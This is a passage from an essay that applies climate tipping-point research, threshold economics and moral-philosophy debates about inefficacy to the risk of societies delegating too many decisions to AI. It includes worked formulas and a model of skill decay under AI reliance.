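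If conditions change faster than a system can adjust, it may also tip at a level of warming it would have survived had the change been slower. Researchers call this rate-induced tipping, and some ocean models show it in the Atlantic circulation. In *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) describe the classic mechanism, in which a slowly changing condition crosses a critical value, as just one of many.

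### 1.5 °C as a policy benchmark

Kopp and colleagues use a thought experiment to show what a true physical threshold would justify. If scientists knew that sustained warming above exactly 1.50 °C would commit the world to losing the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets and coral reefs everywhere, it might be worth an enormous effort to stop at 1.49 °C, perhaps including emergency measures such as spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere.

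"Exceeding 1.5 °C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points", a 2022 review, concluded that the world might already have passed the tipping points of five systems, and that the likelihood of passing these and others would keep growing with warming. It did not find that 1.5 °C had any special physical significance. That figure is a policy benchmark, which people chose in order to limit the total harm.

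Many people have confused the 1.5 °C limit with a tipping point. Interviews and surveys suggest that the confusion was common even among participants in the 2017 climate negotiations, and the phrase "the 1.5 °C tipping point" and others like it appear in both news reports and scientific papers. Kopp and colleagues worry that this could lead governments to take dangerous emergency measures to stay below an arbitrary number, or persuade people that nothing is worth doing once the world has passed it. Kopp also told the climate news site Grist that if people believe 1.5 °C is a tipping point and see nothing happen when the world crosses it, they may stop trusting scientists' warnings about real dangers.

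The critics still support the Paris limits as useful milestones. They also want scientists to separate outcomes known to be unlikely from outcomes whose likelihood is unknown, and they suggest calling the second kind "potential surprises". A planner who hears that a collapse is "low-likelihood" may think the chance is about 1%, when no one can put a number on it.

### The replies

Lenton told Grist that the critique misrepresented his and his colleagues' efforts to clarify the concept and could give readers the false impression that tipping points do not exist. He has a point about the definitions, since Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023) had already allowed for tipping points that are neither abrupt nor irreversible. But such a broad definition also supports the critics' complaint that the term covers too much.

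In *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, including Lenton, propose that a true tipping point needs three properties: self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold, and persistence, meaning that the system does not return by itself when the original pressure eases. By this definition, the spread of smartphones was not a tipping point, because it had feedback and persistence but no sharp threshold.

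Their account of feedback helps with the sea ice dispute. Suppose each unit of change causes *g* further units in the next round:

Δx(t + 1) = g × Δx(t)

The effect of a small push dies away if *g* is below 1 and keeps growing without any further push if *g* is above 1. Abrams and colleagues report that 1 °C of Arctic warming removes about 2.5 million square kilometres of sea ice, and that the darker water then absorbs enough sunlight to add another 0.3–0.5 °C. If every round works like this one, *g* is between 0.3 and 0.5, so the warming stops once the original degree has grown to between 1.4 °C and 2 °C.

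Abrams and colleagues also accept that a single number usually doesn't describe a threshold correctly. In some conditions the Amazon rainforest might survive the loss of half its trees, while in a hotter and drier climate it might collapse after losing a fifth. The threshold depends on the combination of temperature, rainfall, fire and deforestation, so a level of deforestation that is safe today may become dangerous even if no one fells another tree. This answers the charge of oversimplification, but it makes the threshold harder to locate and use as a target.

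Börner and Dijkstra would go further and drop abruptness and irreversibility from the definition, because they consider neither necessary nor sufficient for tipping. A simple system with no tipping point can look irreversible for a while because inertia delays its return. The two define a tipping event as a persistent, disproportionate change driven by a self-amplifying feedback. In the test they propose, researchers first check whether a model in which the response stays proportional to the pressure can explain the data. If it can't, they look for a feedback that can, and check that the new behaviour lasts at least as long as the transition did. This makes claims of tipping easier to refute, but researchers can complete the test only after the event, too late to help anyone avoid it.

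#### Agreement on increments

The two sides largely agree that each increment of warming matters. The University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, which Lenton led and 160 scientists wrote, states that every fraction of a degree and every year above 1.5 °C matters for preventing tipping. In *Governance of Earth system tipping points*, the report's section on policy, Milkoreit and Willcock (2025) say that each additional 0.1 °C raises the risk. They argue that uncertainty about the thresholds strengthens the case for precaution, since the changes could be severe and permanent.

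The remaining dispute is whether tipping points need their own policies. Milkoreit and Willcock think they do, because most climate law treats climate change as gradual and reversible. Kopp and colleagues ask what a government would do if, and only if, it knew that a tipping point was close. For most proposed tipping points, they find no answer beyond cutting emissions faster or trying risky geoengineering. Their question is a good test of any threshold claim, because a threshold that wouldn't change anyone's decision is of little use in policy, even if it is real.

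In *Global warming*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, Throp and Laybourn (2023) object to the slogan that every degree counts. They say that each degree is important, but the ones that trigger tipping points are more important. This must be right in hindsight. If the Atlantic circulation collapsed at 2.3 °C, the last tenth of a degree would have done far more damage than the tenth before it.

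How well people can tell in advance which increments of warming are most dangerous depends on how precisely they know where a threshold lies. For warm-water coral reefs, the estimated threshold is between 1.0 °C and 1.5 °C, so a tenth of a degree within that range is more dangerous to reefs than one well below it. For the Atlantic circulation, the estimated range is so wide that hardly any increment stands out as especially dangerous. Throp and Laybourn's objection does show that "every fraction matters" is a weaker claim than "every fraction matters equally", and the evidence supports only the weaker claim.

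### Overshoot

Overshoot means passing a temperature limit and later returning below it. The temperature is averaged over thirty years, so one year above 1.5 °C does not mean the limit has been passed. To bring the temperature down, people would have to remove more carbon dioxide from the atmosphere than they emit.

*The implications of overshooting 1.5 °C on Earth system tipping elements* (Ritchie, Steinert et al., 2026) reviews what would happen to the systems that might tip. Its central finding is that a system can sometimes survive a brief crossing of its threshold. An ice sheet responds so slowly that the temperature may fall again before the ice has changed much. Coral reefs respond within years, so they lack this protection. The table gives some of the estimates the review uses, with ranges in brackets.

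| System | Threshold (°C of warming) | Time to tip (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.2 (1.0–1.5) | 10 |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 (0.8–3.0) | 10,000 (1,000–15,000) |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 (1.0–3.0) | 2,000 (500–13,000) |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 (2.0–6.0) | 100 (50–200) |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0 (1.4–8.0) | 50 (15–300) |

Mathematical theory gives a rough rule for how long a system can stay beyond its threshold. For a given risk, the permitted time falls with the square of the peak:

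(peak above the threshold)² × (time above the threshold) = constant

In the review's example, a system has a 1% chance of tipping if the temperature stays above its threshold for 100 years, peaking 0.1 °C above it. The chance is the same for 25 years with a peak of 0.2 °C, or four years with a peak of 0.5 °C.

Ritchie and colleagues estimate how much lowering temperatures after a peak would reduce tipping. If warming settled at 2 °C, it would be about as likely as not that five systems tipped. If it peaked at 2 °C and fell to 1.5 °C within a century, the equivalent number would be three. The benefit would be larger after a 3 °C peak, but they do not consider it feasible to remove carbon fast enough to return from that peak within a century.

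The rule comes from simple models with one smooth threshold, and it has exceptions. Rate-induced tipping can make some fast overshoots more dangerous than slower ones. The thresholds for the ice sheets may also lie below 1.5 °C, so the review recommends returning to about 1 °C in the long run.

Even if overshooting 1.5°C triggered no tipping points, bringing the temperature back down would not undo all the effects. Wunderling (2026), in *Implications of Overshooting 1.5°C for Earth System Tipping Points*, lists air temperature and rainfall as reversible globally, but not in every place. Returning to the earlier temperature would not reverse sea-level rise, glacier melt, carbon loss from thawed permafrost or extinctions.

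The University of Hamburg's *Is Climate Overshoot the New Tipping Points?* observes that some researchers prefer to talk about overshoot instead of tipping points. Overshoot conveys irreversible loss and urgency, but a policy benchmark is enough to define it, so nobody has to prove that a physical threshold exists. It also leaves less room for fatalism, because returning to the limit is always better than staying above it.

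#### Projections in 2026

Ritchie and colleagues, writing in February 2026, expect the world to pass the 1.5 °C limit in the late 2020s or the 2030s, and Wunderling calls passing it inevitable. Current policies would lead to about 2.6 °C of warming later this century. For warming to return to 1.5 °C by 2100, it can peak at no more than about 1.8 °C, given how much carbon people could realistically remove.

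On current policies, the world would exceed the 1.5 °C limit by more than a degree and not return below it this century. The University of Exeter report adds that warming would probably still pass 2 °C before 2100 under governments' existing pledges. It also finds that coral reefs are already crossing their threshold, at 1.4 °C. If so, one of the clearest cases of tipping so far began before warming reached 1.5 °C, which people had mistaken for the tipping point.

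### What carries over to delegation

Scientists measure warming with thermometers and express it as a single number, and its main known cause is greenhouse gases. Delegation, like influence, comes in many kinds that nobody knows how to add up, so it has no such scale. The rule that every fraction of a degree matters assumes that increments can be measured, so it doesn't directly carry over to delegation.

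The climate rule also assumes that more is worse. Warming brings some local benefits, but hardly anyone wants it for its own sake. People value the energy from burning coal and oil, and they can get it in other ways. With delegation, the step itself is often the benefit. The tenant with the lease gained influence by delegating, so minimizing all delegation would take away some of the influence the policy was supposed to protect. Delegation has no counterpart to net-zero emissions as a target. The closest equivalent of the climate rule would apply only to steps that make decisions harder to contest or reverse, and somebody would have to identify those steps.

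The evidence for thresholds is also weaker for AI delegation than for climate. Climate scientists have well-tested physics and traces of abrupt changes in the distant past, yet they still can't place the Atlantic threshold to within several degrees. There is no past case of a society losing self-government through automation, so anyone who names the percentage of automated decisions at which it would happen is almost certainly guessing. Krueger and colleagues report that the tipping points researchers found in American neighbourhoods differed from city to city and that their causes shifted between 1970 and 2010. A society's limits on delegation could move in the same way, as people react to what they learn and change their laws or their minds.

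The distinctions from the climate debate are more useful than its numbers. The tax office whose last auditor retired lost its capacity slowly and could not regain it without outside help, so it resembled a melting ice sheet more than a sudden collapse. A law that reserved half of all public decisions for people would set a policy benchmark, and a quiet year at 49% would not show that the law was pointless. Ten uneventful years after a large delegation to AI would be reassuring if the danger lay in a fixed threshold and the effects appeared quickly, but much less so if each year carried a small chance of a crisis that people could no longer handle.

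The idea of overshoot applies partly to delegation. A ministry could probably rehire most of its caseworkers after two years without them, but not after twenty, so how long people delegate may matter as much as how much they delegate. But there is no reason to expect the inverse-square rule to hold for ministries. Slow systems may also be harder to restore. A slow response protects an ice sheet during a short overshoot, but a profession that takes a generation to disappear may also take a generation to rebuild.

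A result from physics suggests how to tell which framing fits a particular society. Krueger and colleagues describe a model that treats a material as a bundle of fibres sharing a load. When one fibre breaks, the others take on its share. If all the fibres are equally strong, the first few breaks can bring down the whole bundle without warning. If their strengths vary widely, the damage builds up gradually and there is no single catastrophic threshold. Institutions that all relied on the same AI system and had all dismissed their staff might resemble the uniform bundle, while a more varied set might lose capacity gradually. Krueger and colleagues warn that a result from one system holds in another only if the assumptions do, and nobody has yet shown that institutions pass on their burdens as fibres do. If they do, how uniformly a society chooses to delegate would help determine whether it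 has a sharp threshold.

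## Risk from each step when the threshold is unknown

If nobody knows where a society's point of no return is, the risk can rise smoothly with each step, even if the point itself is sharp. *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making* (2012), a blog post for environmental managers, illustrates this with an ecosystem that collapses once a measure of the pressure on it passes 0.5. Managers who know the threshold can prevent a certain collapse by stopping a rise from 0.49 to 0.51. If 0.5 is only their best guess and they are very unsure of it, stopping the same rise lowers the chance of collapse by only 4 percentage points.

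The same reasoning connects the two framings of delegation, and a simple formula shows how.

### One formula for both framings

Let D be the amount of delegation, on a scale from 0 (people make every decision) to 100 (AI systems make them all). T is the threshold on the same scale, and F(D) is the probability that T is at or below D. Nobody can measure delegation this way, so the numbers that follow only illustrate the logic. The expected loss from delegating up to D is

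expected loss = aD + B × F(D)

Here a is the harm that each point of delegation does whether or not society ever crosses the threshold, and B is the additional loss if it does. One more point costs about

a + B × f(D)

where f(D) is the probability that the threshold lies within that next point.

In the continuous framing, the emphasis is on a, and in the threshold framing, it is on B × f(D). People who think AI mostly increases human influence can set a below zero. People who doubt there is a point of no return can set F(100) well below 1. Both groups could accept the formula while disagreeing about the sizes of its two terms.

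With a = 1 and B = 1,000, and judging before any delegation has happened, one more point costs:

| What people know about T | From 20 to 21 | From 64 to 65 | From 80 to 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 64.5 | 1 | 1,001 | 1 |
| It is between 60 and 70 | 1 | 101 | 1 |
| It could be anywhere | 11 | 11 | 11 |

A society that goes to 100 has an expected loss of 1,100 units in every row, but the rows differ in how that loss is spread across the steps. If the threshold T is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, each point of delegation adds 1 percentage point of risk. If people know that T lies between 60 and 70, steps below 60 add no risk, and each point of delegation within that range adds 10 percentage points.

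Knowing more about T is therefore valuable. Suppose each point of delegation also brings 5 units of benefit. If T could be anywhere, no step is worth its expected loss of 11 units. If people learn that T lies between 60 and 70, they can delegate up to 60 and stop there, for a net gain of 240 units. A reader's comment under *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making* compares the problem to picking berries near a cliff in fog. A picker who knows where the edge is to within 100 metres, rather than a kilometre, has 900 more metres of ground to pick from.

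Not knowing T doesn't make every value of T equally likely. The danger may come from interactions between AI-run functions, and the number of interacting pairs grows roughly with the square of D. Someone who claims to know nothing about T could spread the probability evenly over D and get a 40% chance that T is at or below 40, or spread it evenly over the number of pairs and get 16%. If every value in the 1.4 °C to 8 °C range for the Atlantic circulation were equally likely, each tenth of a degree would add about 1.5 percentage points of risk, but nobody has even a range that wide for delegation.

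### What people learn from an uneventful past

Suppose society has reached 40, and people would notice at once if it crossed the threshold. If nothing has happened, T must be in the remaining 60 points, so the next point carries a risk of 1/60, or about 1.7%. At 90, the risk would be 1/10. The general expression for this risk is f(D)/(1 − F(D)), which economists call the hazard rate. It rises here because fewer places remain where the threshold could be, even though nobody has seen any sign of danger.

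If society can cross the threshold without noticing, an uneventful past doesn't show that the threshold is still ahead. At 40, there is already a 40% chance that society has crossed it. The next point adds 1 percentage point to that chance. This is less than the 1/60 risk society would face if it knew it hadn't crossed, but only because the damage may already have happened.

Most real cases probably lie between these two, with a crossing that becomes apparent after a delay. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) models this situation. Its example is the Greenland ice sheet, which responds so slowly that nobody can tell whether it passed its threshold in the 1970s or won't reach it for years. The paper defines the "legacy of the past" as the probability that earlier steps have already triggered a catastrophe that has yet to occur. This probability falls with each year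 that passes without a catastrophe and rises with each step past the furthest point reached so far.

Suppose a society past its threshold has a 10% chance each year of a crisis that everyone would notice. If a society raises delegation from 0 to 40 at once, the legacy, or the chance that it has already passed the threshold, is 40%. After ten years without a crisis, the legacy falls to about 19%, and after thirty to about 3%. If the society had instead climbed to 40 by one point a year without a crisis, its legacy would be about 14% on arrival. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) compares two similar paths. Survival is good evidence that the threshold is still ahead if most of the increase happened long ago, but almost no evidence if most of it is recent. Most delegation to capable AI systems is only a few years old, so the lack of a crisis so far is little evidence that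 it is safe.

This kind of learning also requires that crossing the threshold eventually cause a visible event, and in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario it might not. The 40% would then stay the same no matter how many decades passed without such an event. Only a direct test, such as trying to take a function back from AI, could reduce it.

### Where the formula breaks down

The two terms behave differently when people reverse a step. Going from 65 back to 50 recovers 15 units of the first kind of harm, but if the threshold was at 62, retreating may not undo the crossing. The second term should therefore use M, the highest level that society has ever reached:

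expected loss = aD + B × F(M)

For this reason, Liski and Salanié warn against treating an unknown threshold as harm that varies smoothly and depends only on the current level. A brief overshoot may be an exception if the society responds slowly enough that it can return in time.

The formula supports the claim that every step adds risk only where the threshold might lie in the next stretch of new ground. If a country has already been at 50, a crossing would have shown at once, and the threshold doesn't move, then the country can retreat to 30 and return to 50 without any new threshold risk. Each step back would still add a, but a might be negative.

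If the economy, the state and culture have separate thresholds, the second term becomes a sum, B₁F₁(D) + B₂F₂(D) and so on. With a thousand small thresholds spread along the scale, the sum would be almost indistinguishable from aD, and the two framings would be nearly equivalent. But the terms can be added this way only if the thresholds are independent. In a climate model by the economists Lemoine and Traeger (2014), crossing one tipping point strengthens warming, which makes crossing others more likely. Similarly, a country whose courts could no longer work without AI might find it harder to keep control of its ministries, so the full harm from losing control of the courts would include part of the harm from losing control of the ministries.

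Using F(D) also means assuming that only the amount of delegation matters. If the threshold also depends on how fast people delegate, or in what order, two societies at a delegation level of 40 can face different dangers even if they have the same beliefs and history of quiet years. And if chance decides the outcome, as it does in the ocean simulations that Kopp and colleagues cite, there may be no fixed T to discover.

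The formula is worst at handling differences in kind between steps. Suppose one ministry lets AI translate its tourist brochures, a second lets AI audit the AI systems that other ministries use, and a third uses AI to train human inspectors. Each step might count as one point, so a policy that only counted points would treat all three alike. But the second step could bring the threshold closer, and could also hide the crossing from the people who would have noticed it, while the third would push the threshold further away.

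### What the optimal-policy models recommend

Economists have studied unknown thresholds for about fifty years, mostly for pollution and natural resources. In a typical model, a planner weighs the benefits of raising a stock, such as the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, against the chance of crossing the threshold. The planner knows the benefits, the damage from crossing and the probabilities, and aims for the best expected outcome.

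If crossing the threshold is immediately obvious, the best policy is often to stay at the current level. Liski and Salanié restate this result, which Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel first proved in 1994. From a low level, the planner expands until the risk of another step outweighs its benefit. A planner who inherits a somewhat higher level should neither expand, because that is too risky, nor retreat, because the current level has proved safe. For delegation, this would support a freeze rather than a reversal.

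Taking smaller steps doesn't necessarily reduce the risk. *Threatening thresholds?* (Diekert 2017) studies people who share a resource such as an underground reservoir, which salt water will ruin if they pump out too much. When they pump more and nothing happens, they learn that the new level is safe, but not how close they now are to the threshold. Diekert finds that they should experiment at most once, and that the more valuable their safe level is, the less they should risk it. In the worked example, the chance of crossing the threshold when moving from a safe 40 to 50 is 10/60, whether society takes one jump or ten small steps. Small steps are better if crossing by a little does less damage than crossing by a lot, which Diekert treats as an extension of the model. They are also better if warning signs appear before the threshold, or if pauses between steps allow time for a delayed crisis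 to appear.

#### Fatalism or caution

The planner's problem is harder when the threshold can be crossed without anyone noticing. If a catastrophe is probably already under way, one could argue for enjoying the benefits while they last or for cutting back to prepare. Liski and Salanié show when each is right. They compare the planner to a skater on thin ice, who can still turn back after the first crack. The harm when the ice breaks depends on how far the skater is from shore.

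In one of their two main cases, the planner should stop expanding where

benefit of one more step = k × [(1 − π) × h × L + π × L′]

Here π is the legacy, h is the hazard rate, and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens. L′ is how much one more step would increase that loss, and k is a discount for the delay. The first part in brackets is the loss from possibly triggering a catastrophe, and the second is the loss from worsening one that is already coming.

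Suppose h is 1/60 and L is 600, so the expected loss from triggering the catastrophe is 10. If a further step would make a catastrophe that is already coming worse by only 2, a planner who becomes convinced that it is coming has less reason to hold back. The optimal policy is then fatalistic, meaning that a higher legacy leads to more expansion. If each step would instead make the catastrophe worse by 30, a higher legacy calls for more caution.

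Liski and Salanié apply this to a pandemic in which too many infections might overwhelm hospitals. A planner who cares mainly about economic activity lets infections rise, and tolerates even more if they have recently risen fast. A planner who puts more weight on saving lives may start with a strict lockdown, relax it as weeks pass without hospitals being overwhelmed, and eventually accept at least as many infections as when the lockdown began.

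Delegation seems closer to the cautious case if a crisis does less damage where more people can still do the work. A society that had delegated very quickly would then do best to rebuild some human capacity, and resume delegating once enough time had passed without a crisis. This advice depends on the crisis being visible and on society being able to reduce its delegation. If crossing the threshold led instead to a permanent condition that nobody could soften, L′ would be close to zero and the best policy in the model would be fatalism.

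Guillouet and Martimort build that assumption into their model. Crossing the threshold raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe that ends all further benefits, regardless of how much people have done by then. Early on, the planner holds back because crossing is irreversible. Survival then strengthens the case for restraint, since it suggests that the threshold has not yet been crossed. But as the planner becomes almost certain that it has been crossed, restraint no longer helps, and actions rise to the level that someone who ignored the future would choose. Acting on this last result would be dangerous for a government that was wrong about where the threshold could lie.

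#### How much caution

The best-known numbers come from climate economics. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) added unknown temperature thresholds to a model of the climate and the economy. In its main simulations, the optimal near-term carbon tax rose by up to 45%, and peak warming was up to 0.5 °C lower. Part of the tax increase comes from the added chance of crossing a threshold, which corresponds to B × f(D). The rest comes from the possibility that emissions do more harm once a threshold has been crossed. The published version, *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), found that possible tipping points raise the optimal tax by more as time goes on.

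In these simulations the thresholds justify a higher tax on each tonne of carbon, but not an immediate end to emissions. A much larger B would change that, and B is what people disagree about most when the loss is permanent. The 2012 paper also considers planners who especially dislike risks whose probabilities they don't trust. In theory this dislike could raise or lower the tax, but in the simulations the tax rose slightly.

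*Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold* (Brozovic and Schlenker, 2011) found that reducing uncertainty can first increase and then decrease the best level of precaution. The step from 62 to 63 shows how this can happen. If the threshold, T, could be anywhere, the step adds 1 percentage point of risk. If people learn that T lies between 60 and 70, it adds 10. If they learn that T is exactly 64.5, it adds none.

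Most of these models leave out random shocks. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) points out that existing studies treat the path towards the threshold as predictable once the planner has chosen what to do. But a recession might force ministries to cut staff faster than intended, and move a society from 58 to 63 without anyone deciding to delegate more. A planner who allowed for such shocks would usually keep some distance from the threshold. An economist commenting on the 2012 blog post suggested an exception very close to the threshold, where a little extra care may achieve almost nothing because the next shock will probably push the system over anyway.

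### Does one organisation's step make a difference?

Each organization, such as a bank or a ministry, decides how much of its own staff's work to delegate to AI, and no planner sets the total for society. Each can say, with some justification, that its own step makes little difference to society's position. Philosophers have debated this excuse for decades, using examples such as pollution, overfishing and factory farming.

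*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011), a response to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), describes two ways in which many acts can together do great harm although each seems to do none. In a triggering case, most acts have no effect, but one sets off the harm. In an imperceptible-difference case, each act has an effect too small for anyone to feel. Triggering corresponds to the threshold term in the formula, and imperceptible differences are one way to understand the continuous term.

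Kagan uses expected value to handle triggering cases. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. A customer who buys one chicken has a 24 in 25 chance of changing nothing and a 1 in 25 chance of causing another 25 chickens to live and die in a factory farm. The expected effect is one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered chickens one at a time. More generally, if n similar acts together do harm B and good g, each act has an expected harm of B/n and does good of g/n. If the acts together do more harm than good, so does each act in expectation.

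A single step can carry a serious risk even if it is one of 10,000 equal steps, so an official can't dismiss it as too small to matter. Suppose that one of those steps will end self-government in a country of 50 million people, and nobody knows which. Each step then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking self-government from all 50 million. In expectation, that is as bad as taking it from 5,000 people for certain, which is a lot of harm to accept for a slightly faster permit office. A step can still be justified if its own benefits are large enough.

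#### Buffers

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that the chance of triggering the harm is usually nowhere near 1/n. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Kagan's reasoning seems to imply that each sale has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 extra shirts, and so causes about one extra shirt on average. But anyone who knows Richard's sales record knows that he will almost certainly never sell 18,001 shirts in a month, so the expected effect of buying one is close to zero. Budolfson thinks that real supply chains and power grids contain similar buffers, and that the buffers' reliability matters more than their size.

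He is right that 1/n does not always hold. If people know that T lies between 60 and 70, and delegation will stay near 20, one more step adds no threshold risk. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) replies that a buffer that removes the individual's reason for restraint removes the group's reason too. If delegation does stop near 20, all the steps together add no threshold risk either. This reply removes the supposed conflict between what individuals and groups should do, but it gives the individual no new reason to hold back.

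For delegation, the more important issue is where society will end up. A ministry that takes a step at 20 raises the final total by one point. If everyone else's steps would bring society to 50, the extra point is harmless. If they would bring it to 64, the extra point adds 10 percentage points of risk. If they would bring it to 90, it adds none, because society would have crossed the threshold anyway. If the final total is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the ministry's step adds 10% × 10%, or 1 percentage point, the same as when nobody knew where T was. Uncertainty about other people's choices spreads the risk across steps, just as uncertainty about the threshold does.

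Budolfson's objection is strongest where people have years of reliable data, as Richard's customers do. Nobody has such data on how far delegation will go or how much slack institutions have. Estimating each act's risk as an equal share of the total is therefore more reasonable for delegation than for T-shirts, though it is still a guess.

#### Losses nobody notices

Kagan adapts an example of Parfit's to discuss imperceptible differences. A thousand people each control one switch on a torture machine. Together the switches cause terrible pain, but the victim can't feel the difference between 777 switches and 778. Parfit answers that an act can harm people imperceptibly. Kagan finds this hard to believe about pain, because what matters is how it feels. He argues instead that cases like this are triggering cases, so some switch must make a difference that matters.

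In a 2011 reply to Kagan, Julia Nefsky argues that he too quickly dismisses the possibility of a series like the grains in the sorites paradox, where no single addition makes the victim feel worse but a thousand together do. If she is right, expected value can't explain what is wrong with flipping one switch, because there may be no chance that it makes a difference to the pain.

Delegation avoids much of this dispute because people can lose influence without noticing, just as listeners can have AI-generated music in their playlists without knowing. Kagan himself allows that parts of well-being other than experience might come in imperceptible amounts. If a council hands one kind of planning decision to an AI system and residents can no longer appeal to a person, they have lost some influence, even if none of them ever tries to appeal. Defenders of the continuous framing can therefore accept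 unnoticed harms without believing in unfelt pain, but they still have to show that the particular step reduced people's influence.

One could instead hold each participant responsible for an equal share of the total harm, whatever effect its own act had. Kagan rejects this view using another example from Parfit. If five people save 25 lives when four people would have been enough, each gets credit for five lives under this view. The fifth person would then seem justified in joining them instead of saving a stranger whom nobody else could reach. A group might also have a duty that no member has alone, but a ministry is only part of society, and it is unclear how much of society's duty falls on it.

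#### If we don't, a rival will

Firms often excuse delegation not because its effect is tiny, but because somebody else would bring about the same outcome if they held back. Venkatesh discusses this problem, called pre-emption, in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*. If a bank keeps its loan officers and loses all its customers to a rival that uses AI, the total amount of delegation is the same as if the bank had used AI itself. In that case, neither Kagan's argument from expected value nor Parfit's argument from imperceptible harms would give the bank a reason to refrain.

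But complete replacement must be rare. If the rival picks up nine-tenths of the loans, the bank's restraint still leaves people in charge of the other tenth. The excuse is also much weaker for ministries, because a national tax office that keeps its auditors has no competitor that could take over their work with software.

Even a firm that accepts that its step adds risk has an incentive to take it. Diekert shows that the firm that pushes further gets the benefit, while everyone shares the added risk. Suppose 100 firms would share a loss of 1,000 units equally, and each step adds 1 percentage point of risk. One step adds an expected loss of 10 units, but the firm that takes it bears only 0.1 of a unit, so it gains if the step is worth more than that to it. If nothing goes wrong, the other firms learn that the new level is safe, but only if they would have noticed the threshold being crossed.

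## How feedback between skill and reliance creates a threshold

The formula for expected loss assumes a threshold without explaining why one would exist. A possible cause is a feedback loop in which relying on AI reduces people's skill, which leads them to rely on it more. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models this loop for a single learner. In the model, the same person using the same AI system faces a smooth decline under one assumption about behaviour and a sharp threshold under another.

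### Fixed and adaptive delegation

The learner does many similar tasks, such as checking tax returns, and delegates a share p of them to AI. The learner's skill, θ, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect unaided work), and the AI system's skill is on the same scale. Unaided work builds skill. Delegated tasks let it decay, and Δ is the strength of that decay. At any moment,

rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

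The first term in the square brackets is what the learner gains from the tasks they still do, and the second is what they lose from the tasks they don't. The factor θ(1 − θ) keeps skill between 0 and 1.

If an employer fixes p, skill settles where the two terms balance:

long-run skill = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

With Δ = 2, a learner who always delegates 30% of tasks ends up with a skill of about 0.54, and one who always delegates 36% ends up at about 0.47, regardless of their starting skill. Each extra percentage point of delegation lowers long-run skill slightly and there is no threshold, as one would expect under the continuous framing.

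But people often choose how much to delegate. Huang and Vishnoi assume that they go by results:

rate of change of p = κ × p(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − AI skill)²]

The squared terms measure how badly the learner and the AI system do the task, and κ sets how quickly the learner changes habits. The learner delegates more when the AI does better than the learner, and less when it does worse.

Suppose the AI system and two learners all start with a skill of 0.5. The first learner starts by delegating 30% of tasks, which leaves just enough practice for their skill to rise. They become better than the AI system, so they delegate less, practise more, and end up with full skill. The second starts by delegating 36%, which leaves slightly too little practice. They fall behind the AI system, delegate more, and end up with no skill. For learners who start at 0.5, the boundary between these outcomes is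 delegating one-third of tasks.

The table shows the long-run skill of learners who start at 0.5.

| Share delegated at the start | If the share stays fixed | If it adapts, with AI skill 0.5 | If it adapts, with AI skill 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.54 | 1 | 0 |
| 36% | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |

A system with two stable outcomes is bistable, and it is path-dependent because its outcome depends on where it starts. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the boundary between the outcomes rises with skill, so a beginner can cross it by delegating a share of tasks that would be safe for an expert. Someone who practises before delegating can therefore keep skill that they would lose by doing the same things in the opposite order.

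### When the boundary moves or disappears

Better AI lowers the boundary. The learner who starts at 30% reaches full skill when the AI system's skill is 0.5, but loses all skill when it is 0.6. When it is 0.9, even a learner as skilled as the AI has to delegate less than about 5% of tasks to stay below the boundary.

The boundary exists only because, in the model, anyone who practises enough becomes perfect and so eventually beats any imperfect AI system. If practice could raise people's skill only to 0.8 and the AI system were at 0.9, AI would always look better and every learner would drift towards full delegation. For tasks that AI already does better than any human could, this reasoning suggests that people would generally lose their skill, with no threshold above which they would keep it.

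That need not happen if people have reasons to practice other than getting the best result. Chess programs have been stronger than the best human players for about two decades, yet people still become excellent at chess because they enjoy it and tournaments ban computer help.

The loop may also be missing for less encouraging reasons, such as the lack of resources that the US agriculture department official described. If p depends only on budgets, it doesn't change with skill, and the model again produces a smooth curve. Staff would still lose skill, but there would be no boundary at which a small difference in delegation decided the outcome.

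Huang and Vishnoi checked whether the two outcomes remain under other changes to the model. If people learn by studying what AI produces, the low-skill outcome is no longer zero. When this learning is as strong as the decay, the low-skill outcome is half the AI system's skill, or 0.25 in the example. If the quality of AI output depends partly on the user's skill, for instance because a skilled user gives better instructions, the loop weakens. If the output depends entirely on the user, the loop disappears. Apart from that case, the two outcomes remain in all the variants they tried, though the evidence comes mostly from simulations.

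In this model, a learner with some skill left can recover even from the low-skill outcome, so it isn't a point of no return. The outcome is stable only while the learner can keep choosing AI, which they have no immediate reason to stop doing. If an employer takes AI away, the learner moves back towards full skill. With Δ = 2, full delegation reduces skill from 0.5 to 0.1 in about five units of the model's time, and unaided work restores it to 0.5 in about three.

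Making delegation less attractive can move the boundary back. One intervention that Huang and Vishnoi study adds a penalty for delegating a task, such as extra paperwork. If the AI system improves from 0.5 to 0.6, a penalty of 0.09, in the same units as the squared errors, moves the boundary for a learner at 0.5 back to one-third.

### A simulated collapse

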